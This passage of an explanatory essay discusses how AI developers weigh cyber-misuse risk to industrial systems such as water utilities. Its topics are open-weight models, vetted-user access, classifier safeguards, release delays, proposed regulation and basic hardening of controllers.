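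For industrial systems, the risks can change without any new model. A result about a closed fieldbus would be out of date as soon as somebody published a tool for decoding it, because even a weak model could then use that tool. A model that failed a test in January might pass it in June with better tools. This is especially important for open-weight models, because their developers can't recall them or restore safeguards that users have removed. These developers have to consider what people could add to a model later, while a company that runs its model on its own servers can still change the safeguards.

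If the control arm has a capable open-weight model, a new commercial model may appear to add very little even when the overall danger is high. Anthropic's policy accounts for this by requiring approval from its board and an oversight trust when a decision depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks.

### Who should get access?

Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers, so a result showing that a model has dangerous abilities isn't necessarily a reason to withhold it from everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security professionals. The company's generally available models block most cyber work. OpenAI argues that defenders currently have a temporary advantage and should get powerful models before attackers have similar ones.

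A developer needs one estimate of uplift for the public version, with its safeguards on, and another for the version that vetted users get. The second estimate should include what could happen if somebody stole a vetted user's account. The Mythos scores are relevant to that second estimate. For Fable, the public version, the main question is how often people get past the classifiers.

Restrictions that make sense for ordinary software may work badly for industrial equipment. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers requests to examine compiled programs more typical of attackers. However, water utilities rarely have the source code for their controllers. An engineer who wanted to check a closed PLC for flaws, or replace one whose documentation was lost, could easily look like an attacker. Vetting would solve this for a large security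 company, but a small town's water utility may not know that it can apply to be vetted.

A developer can also delay a model's release to improve its safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in November 2026 and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The delay would help industrial defenders only if Anthropic used some of the time to test for industrial misuse, or the defenders used it to secure their equipment.

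Governments may get more say in these decisions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic has proposed requiring developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results. The proposal defines cyber risk as the large-scale discovery of software flaws. A law with that definition might not cover a model that mainly contributed knowledge of industrial processes, so legislators who want to protect waterworks would have to include industrial tests explicitly.

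They can also reduce the risk without waiting for better evidence about models. OpenAI's proposals include requiring organisations to secure the systems they control and fixing old problems such as weak access controls. Taking a waterworks' controllers off the public internet would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker had a model. That benefit wouldn't depend on a test result that might be out of date within six months.
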